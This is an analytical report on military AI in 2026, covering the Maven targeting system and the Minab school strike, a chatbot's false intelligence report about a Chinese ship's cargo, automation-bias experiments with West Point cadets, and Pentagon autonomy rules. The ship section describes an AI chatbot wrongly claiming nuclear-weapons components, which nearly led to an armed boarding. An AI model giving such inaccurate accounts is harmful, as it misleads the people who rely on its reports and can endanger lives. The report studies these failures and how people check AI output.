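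Success on one kind of puzzle also does not guarantee success on the next. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover by acting. People could solve all of them, but leading models scored below 1% at its release. Scores on the first ARC test also started low and later rose, so a low starting score is not necessarily a permanent limit.

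The most important difference between a puzzle and combat is that an enemy tries to deceive. Suppose a system handles 99 out of 100 kinds of situation correctly and always fails in the other one. If all are equally common, its error rate is 1%. An enemy who discovers the weakness and creates that situation in half of all encounters raises the rate to about 50%. Soldiers fall for tricks too, but they differ in training and temperament, whereas thousands of copies of one model may share the same weakness.

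Programs that performed well on average in simulated dogfights and Go still had weaknesses that an opponent could find. Hunter and Bowen note that Goldfarb and Lindsay were unimpressed by a program that beat an F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights in 2020, because a simpler threat fooled it after it had adapted to complex ones. Hunter and Bowen also cite a 2023 news report about a man who beat a machine at Go, years after programs had overtaken the best human players.

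A more useful test for armed forces would give officers and a model the same incomplete reports, including some planted by an opposing team that had studied both. It would let both choose to wait, and would compare their conclusions with the truth. Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting human answers to their scenarios, as does Drinkall. This would be a start, but neither set of scenarios contains planted reports.

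## The strike on a school in Minab and the Maven targeting system

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, American forces fired two Tomahawk cruise missiles into the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Their targeting database listed the school as a military site. In Drinkall's simulated wars, by contrast, language models sometimes bombed a hospital that the menu had correctly labelled.

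Planners had processed the target with the Maven Smart System, software from the data-analytics company Palantir that combines intelligence and recommends targets. Some critics blamed the AI, while former officials answered that people had given it bad data. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by 26 November 2026, so most of the evidence about the causes comes from unnamed officials.

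### What Maven does

Drones, satellites and radio intercepts produce far more material than analysts can review, so the Pentagon began Project Maven to have software review some of it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes two main parts. One is computer vision, meaning algorithms that developers train on large collections of images and drone video to detect people, vehicles and other objects. The other is a single display that combines all the feeds, which is now the Maven Smart System. Google was the military's first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests, and Palantir replaced it.

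The system now covers much of the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The table combines descriptions from Military Times and *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. The investigation is also the fullest account of the strike.

| Step | What Maven does | What people do |
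|---|---|---|
| Find | Combines more than 150 data inputs, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals | Analysts work out what a site is and keep the databases up to date |
| Select | Classifies possible targets and ranks them by importance | Planners decide what the operation should achieve |
| Plan | Recommends weapons and drafts a strike package | Targeting specialists and lawyers review the proposal |
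| Approve | Presents the combined information | A commander decides |
| Strike and assess | Helps to coordinate the operation | Crews launch the weapons, and analysts study the damage |

These accounts describe Maven as a decision support system. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said people kept final authority over what to attack and when. The newspaper adds that no available reporting establishes that AI chose the school by itself.

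Military Times reports that Maven uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. Like the verdicts of Arkin's ethical governor, the justification is reliable only if the target is labeled correctly. A lawyer who reads only the draft may not notice that the label is wrong.

### How well it recognises objects

According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The Pentagon does not seem to have released newer figures, so nobody outside it can tell how much the software had improved by February 2026.

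Analysts were more accurate on each object, but they can examine far fewer. Suppose 10,000 objects need identifying and the analysts have time for 2,000. At those rates, they get 1,680 right and never see the other 8,000. The software gets 6,000 right and 4,000 wrong. That could be a good trade if the software only suggests where an analyst should look next, but it is a terrible one if each identification leads straight to a strike.

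A system's confidence may not help operators tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Military Times reports on an experimental Air Force targeting program from 2021 that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but rated its confidence at 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the results, attributed the errors to the wrong training data, an instance of distribution shift.

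An earlier strike involving computer vision raises the question of interpretation more directly than Minab does. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was pointed at the compound, but Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two of the three men inside. The survivor, who lost his right arm, said all three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

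Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but it was unclear why someone would be driving past a raid at night. The driver could have been a fighter coming to help or a labourer going home. Detecting the vehicle sooner forced the commander to judge which was more likely but gave him little evidence to go on. Without Maven, the men might have driven past unnoticed, but a car full of fighters might have done so too.

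Shabibi also examined Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found that civilian harm rose, with no sign that the software had reduced it. The military keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted, so the increase can't be attributed to the software, and other changes in the campaign could have caused it. The finding weakens the claim that Maven made strikes safer more than it supports the claim that Maven made them more dangerous.

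### How a school stayed on the target list

Recognition software probably did not cause the error at Minab, because the target was a fixed building that the military already had a record of. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the case, told Military Times that the missiles had almost certainly flown to coordinates that someone gave them.

The entry was about a decade out of date. Straight Arrow News reports that satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and was active on social media.

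In 2019 at least one American analyst noticed changes at the site and logged remarks about them, but in a system not connected to MIDB, the military's main targeting database. MIDB is old, and the Pentagon has been building an AI-powered replacement called MARS. Harici, a Turkish outlet relaying a CNN investigation, says the move to MARS was years behind schedule, so official targeting data still depended on MIDB.

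Critics of military AI worry that no machine would see a painted playground and infer that the site is a school. In the Minab case, a person apparently made at least part of that inference years before the war, but there was no channel for passing the observation to the people who needed it.

Accounts differ on what the military thought the building was. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post story from March, quotes one person as saying the military had identified it as a factory and approved it as a target. A second person knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area but could not say whether the Americans had confused the two. The officials in the Los Angeles Times account describe the building only as a Guard Corps facility. Most later reporting supports a wrong entry rather than a confusion between two buildings, and the two errors would need different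 remedies.

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Guard Corps' navy was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among those the system recommended for the first day. Preparing such a list, which includes assessing how each target serves the operation's aims, had taken staff hours in past conflicts. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes. The Air Force's planning experiments had suggested similar time savings.

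US forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average measures the pace of the strikes, not how long people spent reviewing each target, and no public source gives the review time for the Minab entry.

### Two checks that did not happen

The first missing check was a review of old records. The Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian entries were outdated and needed review, according to three sources in a CNN investigation summarised by Straight Arrow News. Senior commanders approved some of the strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts appeared inside the platform staff used to develop targets.

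The other was a review by specialists in civilian harm. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to map where civilians live and work, estimate who might be present and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Around 200 people once worked on this. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists the teams among several recent improvements, along with using multiple intelligence sources and confirming that a target is lawful before anyone approves a strike.

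Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a few posts to help with the Iran campaign. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were never required. The officials blamed the lack of a review on both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning.

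Invented figures can give a rough idea of how much the cut mattered. If a specialist needs half an hour to review a target, reviewing 1,000 targets takes 500 hours. Ten people working ten-hour days would finish in five days, while one person would need 50. Even the full team would have had to start early or concentrate on sites near homes and schools. The officials were unsure whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

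### The death toll and the unpublished investigation

Reported death tolls run from just over 150 to 182:

- Amnesty International counts 156 dead, including 120 children.
- The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children.
- Military Times gives at least 168, more than 100 of them under the age of 12, and attributes this to UN and Iranian officials.
- Iranian state media gave at least 175, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and at least 168 children and 14 teachers, according to CNN's report in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

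The number 168 appears once as the total and once as the number of children, so somebody may have copied it wrongly. The lower totals fit that explanation.

American responsibility became fairly clear within two weeks. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible, according to Stewart and Ali (2026) in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary finding that Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. NPR (2026) said that a formal investigation to establish how the mistake happened would probably take months.

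By September, officials were saying that investigation had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* said that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing. The report had still not been released on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

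Congress may force the Pentagon to hand over its final report. A provision in the House defence bill would require this within 30 days of the report's completion, but the deadline would not start while the Pentagon says the report is unfinished. Democrats take control of Congress in January and plan broad investigations of the war, according to Yeni Şafak's *US Army major files whistleblower complaint over Iran strike that killed six*.

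Until then, the findings rest on what insiders chose to tell reporters. Those insiders may want to protect their own commands or embarrass the political leadership, and Palantir has contracts to protect. CNN and Bloomberg both describe much the same problems of outdated data and hurry, but their agreement offers only limited support because their unnamed sources could overlap.

The public findings of the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran concern the law more than the software. In September the mission reported that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and said this failure "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report, and a senior administration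 official said that the United States does not target civilians.

### People, software or haste

Former military officials told the news site Semafor that "humans — not AI" were to blame, because people had kept an outdated entry in the database. They are almost certainly right about the origin of the error. A clerk who copied the same coordinates from a paper list would have sent the missiles to the same place, just as the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of faulty maps.

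However, this human failure gives little support to the usual argument for automation, which is that people make mistakes under stress. The crew of the Vincennes had a few minutes to identify an airliner during a gun battle, whereas the Minab entry was wrong for years while analysts worked in offices and the two countries were mostly not at war. Neither fear nor fatigue explains why a note sat in one computer system while planners relied on another.

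The officials close to the Pentagon investigation put more weight on the software. They said some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected that. A Palantir spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software had failed in the Minab strike. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said staff often come to understand such tools differently from what the contracts specify.

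Palantir and the officials can both be right, because software can meet its specification and still mislead people who think it does more. When a screen merges 150 sources into one picture, a busy officer may well assume that the sources have been checked against each other. This is an unusual kind of automation bias, because the staff were reassured by the absence of a warning from Maven rather than misled by a false output.

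This account is harder to reconcile with CNN's, in which warnings about old data did appear and commanders bypassed them. Perhaps the warnings reached senior commanders but not the staff who expected Maven to flag old data. Or they may have appeared on so many entries that people stopped noticing them. The unpublished report could settle this. Better software could help a great deal if no warning reached the people building the list, but if commanders saw one and went ahead, they might have bypassed another warning too.

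A third explanation is that policy was mainly at fault. The administration demanded a very large first strike, commanders approved old entries to meet the demand, and Hegseth had already removed most of the people whose job was to ask about civilians. The United States and its ally chose the day the war began and were not rushing to respond to an incoming missile.

There was a military case for hitting many targets at once, because Iran could move boats, missiles and commanders as soon as the first bombs fell. That case is much weaker for a building. Planners could have delayed the strike until the second day while somebody looked at a recent photograph, and they could have used the minutes that Maven saved for this check.

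Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. He also said operators get very little time to review each set of intelligence. US forces had hit 13,000 targets after a month. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in late November.

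One way to compare the explanations is to change one thing at a time and ask whether the school would have survived.

| Change | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Staff build the same list by hand, without Maven | The school is still hit if it stays on the list, though slower work might have produced a shorter list or left time for a doubt |
| The 2019 note reaches the targeting database | The school is probably spared |
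| Commanders hold every entry with an old-data warning until someone checks it | The school is probably spared, because ordinary satellite images showed the changes |
| Central Command keeps its ten-person team and uses it | Uncertain |
| Software approves strikes without a commander | The school is still hit, unless the software treats an old-data warning as a reason to stop |

On the present evidence, haste explains more of the disaster than reliance on Maven does. Large databases always contain outdated entries, and the military had a warning system and a routine review to catch them. Commanders reportedly set aside the warning system, and the review did not take place. But this judgment depends heavily on CNN's unnamed sources, and the full report could change it.

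The last row of the table weakens a simple defence of human control. Software with a fixed rule never to strike on an expired record would have stopped the attack that the commanders reportedly went ahead with. A person could have written that rule into Maven before the war. Like Arkin's governor, it would have blocked an attack without any understanding of what a school is.

### Software that questions the target

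After the strike, Palantir built a version of this idea. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Maven can now "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target". It also points out inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays a later Bloomberg report, says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes. The software now helps analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military also draws on more public information about civilian activity near targets and has tightened the rules for refreshing old target files before a strike.

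The same person said the new check had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since it comes from one unnamed source and includes no numbers. A fair assessment would require knowing how many targets the software examined, how many of its warnings were correct, and how many bad entries it missed.

Even so, the task suits software much better than deciding what to attack does. It means comparing thousands of records with recent images and public sources, which is dull work where people's attention lapses. Kahneman and Klein expected algorithms to do well in such conditions. Poor visibility also matters less, because an analyst checking whether a building has a playground can use a picture from any clear day in the past year.

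Mistakes also cost less. A wrong recommendation to strike can kill people, while a wrong warning about a fixed building usually costs a second look. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed targets have become civilian sites, and that the software catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the sound targets. It raises

(20 × 0.90) + (980 × 0.05) = 18 + 49 = 67 warnings

At half an hour each, people can examine all 67 in about 34 hours, compared with 500 hours for the whole list. Even a small team could carefully review the 67.

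In this example, the check still misses two of the 20 civilian sites. Those two may be in more danger than before if staff stop looking at entries the software has passed, a mistake some officers reportedly made with the old version of Maven. If a commander overrides all 67 warnings to keep to a timetable, the check won't protect the other 18 either.

Where the software gets its information matters as much as its error rate. A check that uses only the targeting database will confirm whatever the database contains, much as a second Patriot battery confirmed the first one's false missile track. In Minab's case, the useful evidence was outside the database, in satellite images, on the school's website and in the analyst's note. Adding public sources is therefore probably the most valuable of the reported changes.

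Pentagon officials say that Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database. If it detects that a barracks has become a clinic, a person has to transfer that finding to the database, which is the step where the 2019 note was lost. Otherwise, the next planning team may start from the same wrong entry.

Checking what a building is used for also can't prevent every kind of mistake. Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5* describes an attack on 1 September on Kuhestak, about 31 miles south of Minab. The United States said its target was a communications tower, and the strikes killed five civilians at or near a wedding. Nothing public shows whether planners used Maven. The label "communications tower" may have been accurate, but archived images could not have shown who had gathered nearby that evening.

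Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such protective features in AI tools and so rarely get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and software that merely copies existing procedures can repeat that error faster. He also wants the military to assess the results of operations that use AI, because otherwise it cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. Soon after the strike on Minab, the Pentagon instead ordered the armed services to adopt Maven more widely by September.

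## People who check machine output: a false intelligence report and experiments on trust

At Minab, software passed on a mistake that people had made. Later in the same war, a chatbot produced an error, and people caught it only when military aircraft were already in the air for an armed boarding of a Chinese ship.

### The ship's cargo

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN on 18 September. They relied on four unnamed people who knew about the incident, and the Pentagon did not respond to their questions. Other outlets retold CNN's account, so their agreement does not confirm it. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives one of the fuller versions of what happened in the spring of 2026:

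1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, then circulated it.
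4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the boarding, officials examined the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and stopped the operation.

One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says only that a boarding would likely have caused a serious diplomatic incident.

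CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* describes a bot that drew on secret material held by the government, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* describes an analyst who fed the secret material in. If the bot had access to classified databases, it was probably a government tool. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick", so the difference may not matter much.

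Nobody has said what the ship was carrying or, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes, where it was bound. This makes it hard to tell what kind of mistake the chatbot made. It may have invented an item that was not on the manifest. But if the manifest listed, say, vacuum pumps, which can be used to package food or to enrich uranium for weapons, the chatbot could have read it correctly and chosen the wrong explanation. That would be the failure of abduction that critics of military AI predict. A clerk could catch an invented item by comparing the report with the manifest, but catching the bad inference would take someone who knows about pumps.

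It is also unclear how officials found the error. The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts", but the other accounts do not mention them. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that outsiders do not know which checks the report went through or whether the analyst knew it was wrong.

The analyst accepted the chatbot's false answer, and commanders began to act on it before other officials caught the error and stopped them. Supporters and critics of human control can both cite the case, but a single incident is weak evidence for either side. One source said that similar falsehoods had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Without a count of those errors and of how many were caught, there is no way to tell whether people usually catch them or were lucky this time.

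The analyst's second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Military decision-makers are used to trusting reports in the standard format. When analysts wrote these reports by hand, the format was at least a rough sign that somebody had worked through the evidence. A chatbot can produce the same document from an unchecked answer, so the format is now a much weaker sign of that work.

Three senior Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to investigate both this case and Minab, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Their letter called for standards that would keep every AI-generated error out of the intelligence that agencies circulate. No checking procedure can do that, and analysts never kept out all their own errors either. A more realistic aim is to find out how often people catch a machine's mistakes and what makes them better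 at it.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a wrong output, as the analyst did (an error of commission), or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning, as some of Maven's users reportedly did (an error of omission). The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's good advice in favour of their own worse judgment.

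*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, saying that the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of the aircraft as an airliner. But Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had no such identification to reject.

Whether someone trusts a machine too much depends on how accurate both of them are. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the machine is right with probability *q*, the person is right with probability *p*, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the odds that it is the machine are

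*q*(1 − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *q*)]

These odds favour the machine whenever *q* is larger than *p*. A person who is right 77% of the time should defer to a machine that is right 90% of the time, because the machine will be right in about 73% of their disagreements. The same person should overrule a machine that is right 60% of the time, because it will be right in only about 31% of their disagreements. To apply this rule, people need to know both their own accuracy and the machine's, and in a headquarters they often know neither.

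### Testing cadets and the public

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured both errors with an aircraft-identification task. In 2022 they gave it to 9,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They had a guide to three features: the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds and with part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, the sequence was:

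1. The participant identified the aircraft.
2. A supposed team member, described as either an AI or a human analyst, recommended an answer.
3. The participant kept the first answer or changed it.

The researchers varied at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. In some rounds participants received no advice and could not revise their answer.

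According to Kahn and colleagues, automation bias followed a curve like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. A little experience with AI seems to increase misplaced trust, which falls only with more experience. An analyst who has used a chatbot for a few months without noticing a serious mistake may be at the point where misplaced trust is highest.

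In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny bonus in their course marks. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Measure | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
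| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a predicted share of easier rounds where it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their answer when the AI was right, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed their answer after advice from a well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
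| Changed their answer after advice from an adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The measures of right and wrong advice use only the easier rounds because participants could check those aircraft against the guide. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, whichever way one counts. The predicted shares are about twice as high mainly because they exclude rounds in which the AI was right.

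Participants changed their answers about as often with a human adviser as with an AI one. Cadets did so in 6.5% of rounds with an AI adviser and 6.1% with a human. For comparable members of the public, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference is statistically significant, so much of what looks like automation bias in this task may be ordinary deference to a colleague. The false "F-14" label that spread through the crew of the Vincennes also came from a person.

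### What the cadets' results can support

Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI probably made the cadets more careful, but they acknowledge that the study can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, but their explanation about AI is weakened by their own finding that, once the analysis separated the two groups, knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The academy may simply select careful people. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when many more people had tried AI tools.

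The public's practice score of 52% raises another doubt, because guessing between two possible answers would produce about the same score. People who are guessing lose nothing by following an adviser, so some of the public's apparent bias may have been a reasonable response to being bad at the task. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

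The finding on algorithm aversion is weaker. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected good advice at about the same rate, and much more often than they accepted bad advice. But the researchers seem to have counted anyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice, even if the AI had agreed with them. About half of the advice was correct by design, so cadets received correct AI advice in roughly 258 of the 516 rounds. The study classes 229 rounds as aversion. If all of those were real rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in nearly nine of every ten rounds in which the AI was right, although they had scored 77% during practice.

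A rough correction assumes that cadets were as accurate in the timed rounds as in practice. They would then have started with a wrong answer in about 59 of the 258 rounds and changed it in about 29, accepting roughly half of the good advice they needed. The same calculation suggests that the public accepted about a fifth. If so, cadets were better than the public at avoiding both errors. But accuracy probably fell when the rounds were timed, and a slightly uneven split between right and wrong advice would change these numbers a lot, so settling the comparison would require the original data.

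The cadets' low rate of error may not carry over to a headquarters either, because the experiment's adviser was right only about half the time. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. A cadet who resisted that adviser might still accept the first bad answer from a system that had been right 200 times in a row.

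Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that younger analysts are more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny. The West Point results don't contradict this, since the study compared cadets with other young people, not with older officers. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing mid-career and senior officers next.

### Less time for checking

Hou and colleagues noted that people rely less on an AI system's suggestion when they have enough time to study the case before and after seeing it. Time beforehand lets people form their own view, and time afterwards lets them compare the suggestion with the evidence. The aircraft task can't measure either effect, because the researchers made rounds harder by changing both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible.

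Relying more on a machine when in a hurry is not always a bias. Suppose a machine is right 70% of the time and an unhurried officer is right 77% of the time. When they disagree, the officer should overrule the machine. If hurry cuts the officer's accuracy to 60%, the machine will be right in about 61% of their disagreements, and the officer should defer to it. But an officer who always defers approves everything the machine proposes. Together they are right 70% of the time, the same as the machine alone, so the officer's approval adds delay and catches no errors.

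Automation can also create the hurry. Officials told CNN that AI is increasing the pressure on analysts to produce and distribute intelligence quickly. Some invented figures show what that can do to checking. Suppose a staff has 400 minutes a day to check 40 reports, 5% of which are wrong, and that a ten-minute check catches 80% of the errors. AI then raises the number of reports to 200, leaving two minutes for each, and a two-minute check catches only 30%. The number of errors that get through each day is

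before: 40 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.4

after: 200 × 0.05 × 0.70 = 7

The staff handles five times as many reports and misses more than 17 times as many errors, even though the share of wrong reports has not changed. The real volume is already large. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a plan to give the Pentagon's three million personnel access to AI models. According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million have used its GenAI.mil platform, entering tens of millions of prompts within five months. If one prompt in a million led to a false report, there would be dozens of false reports.

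The time pressure that makes automation attractive therefore also weakens the human check on it, so advocates can't claim both the full gain in speed and the full protection of a careful reviewer for the same decision. If a decision has to be made in seconds, an armed force should judge the system by the system's error rate alone, as if no one would review its output. When there is more time, the force can use some of it to check the output. A cargo ship can be followed while somebody reads its manifest, and CNN's sources do not seem to have described any deadline that forced the boarding.

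### Ways to improve the check

People can write down their own answer before they see the machine's. That would fit the research on time beforehand, and everyone in the aircraft task did it. Cadets then changed their answers in only 6.5% of rounds, and the public in 11.6%. (The study's summary tables give rates about twice as high, with no explanation.) But no group saw the advice first, so the experiment doesn't show how much the order helped. Committing to an answer could also make people defend a wrong one. And because forming an independent judgment takes much of the time the machine was meant to save, a staff could probably do it only for its most serious decisions, such as how to respond to a claim that a Chinese ship is carrying nuclear-weapons components.

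Showing the source takes less effort. If the report had quoted the line of the manifest behind its claim, any reader could have compared the two. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti for the finding that the most effective designs encourage users to question an output and verify it independently. But explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A chatbot's fluent account of why the cargo looks suspicious could therefore lead readers to trust a false claim more. Its citations may also be wrong, so somebody has to check the original document.

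The aircraft task offers some direct evidence of how people respond to stated uncertainty. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as well tested, but the label made almost no difference to comparable members of the public. A warning that a system is unproven helps only if it is accurate and users pay attention to it. In the experiment, the researchers randomised whether the advice was correct, so the label told the cadets nothing about the adviser's reliability. Outside the experiment, the cadets' response would usually be sensible, but it can also lead people to trust a system because of something that was never meant as a sign of reliability. The standard format of the report on the Chinese ship had the same effect as a "well tested" label.

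The best evidence that training helps is the gap between the cadets and the public, but selection could also explain it. The cadets' attitudes are at least encouraging. They were more likely than the public to say that AI has many beneficial uses, but also more worried about its dangers. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, whereas the public leaned the other way. A stronger test would randomly assign half of a group of cadets to a course on how AI systems fail, then give everyone an adviser that is right 95% of the time and compare how often the two groups notice its mistakes. Hawley's criticism of Patriot training suggests that the course should include unusual cases as well as drills with known answers.

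A second look stopped the boarding, but Kahn and colleagues tested people working alone, so their results don't measure how much a second reviewer adds. A reviewer has a better chance of catching the false claim with the manifest than with only the finished report, which repeats the claim in the same reassuring format. Each person may also leave the checking to the other, with the analyst sending out a doubtful answer because headquarters will review it, and headquarters trusting it because an analyst sent it. Clear rules about who checks what would reduce that risk, but officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how the military verifies AI-generated information. The timing of the review also matters, because officials had to call off an armed operation when a reviewer would only have had to hold back a document before the report went out.

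## The 2026 dispute over removing people from decisions to use force

How well people check a machine's output matters only while somebody has to approve it. In 2026 officials in several countries debated whether to keep that requirement. The Pentagon also barred the AI company Anthropic from its work after a dispute partly about autonomous weapons. The officials who want more autonomy have said little in public about frightened or tired soldiers. They mostly cite speed, cost and the behaviour of rival countries, and less often argue that autonomy would improve decisions.

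### What the American rules require

A Pentagon memo from January commits the department to becoming "an 'AI-first' warfighting force", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story. Military Times describes the strategy as a redesign of military work around what AI can currently do. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that on 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also told the department to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models.

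Admiral Brad Cooper's statement that people always made the final decision on strikes in Iran described his command's practice, which US policy does not require for every weapon. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define the appropriate level, so a commander who chooses when and where to switch on an autonomous weapon could meet the requirement without approving each attack.

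The directive is more specific about procedure:

- Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before troops receive them. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.
- Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask an operator.
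- Operators need clear information about what the system is doing and a clear way to switch its functions off.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, though they still need testing. One exemption covers human-supervised defensive systems that fire at "materiel targets", meaning objects rather than people, to stop very fast or very large attacks. Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify. The exemption makes sense for stopping a missile that will land in seconds, but it depends on what the designers intend the weapon to hit, and the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were meant to hit missiles.

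The directive applies only to weapons, so a decision support system such as Maven seems to fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. That would bring more scrutiny to the stage where the Minab strike went wrong. However, a review would have caught that kind of error only if the reviewers had deliberately given the software outdated records.

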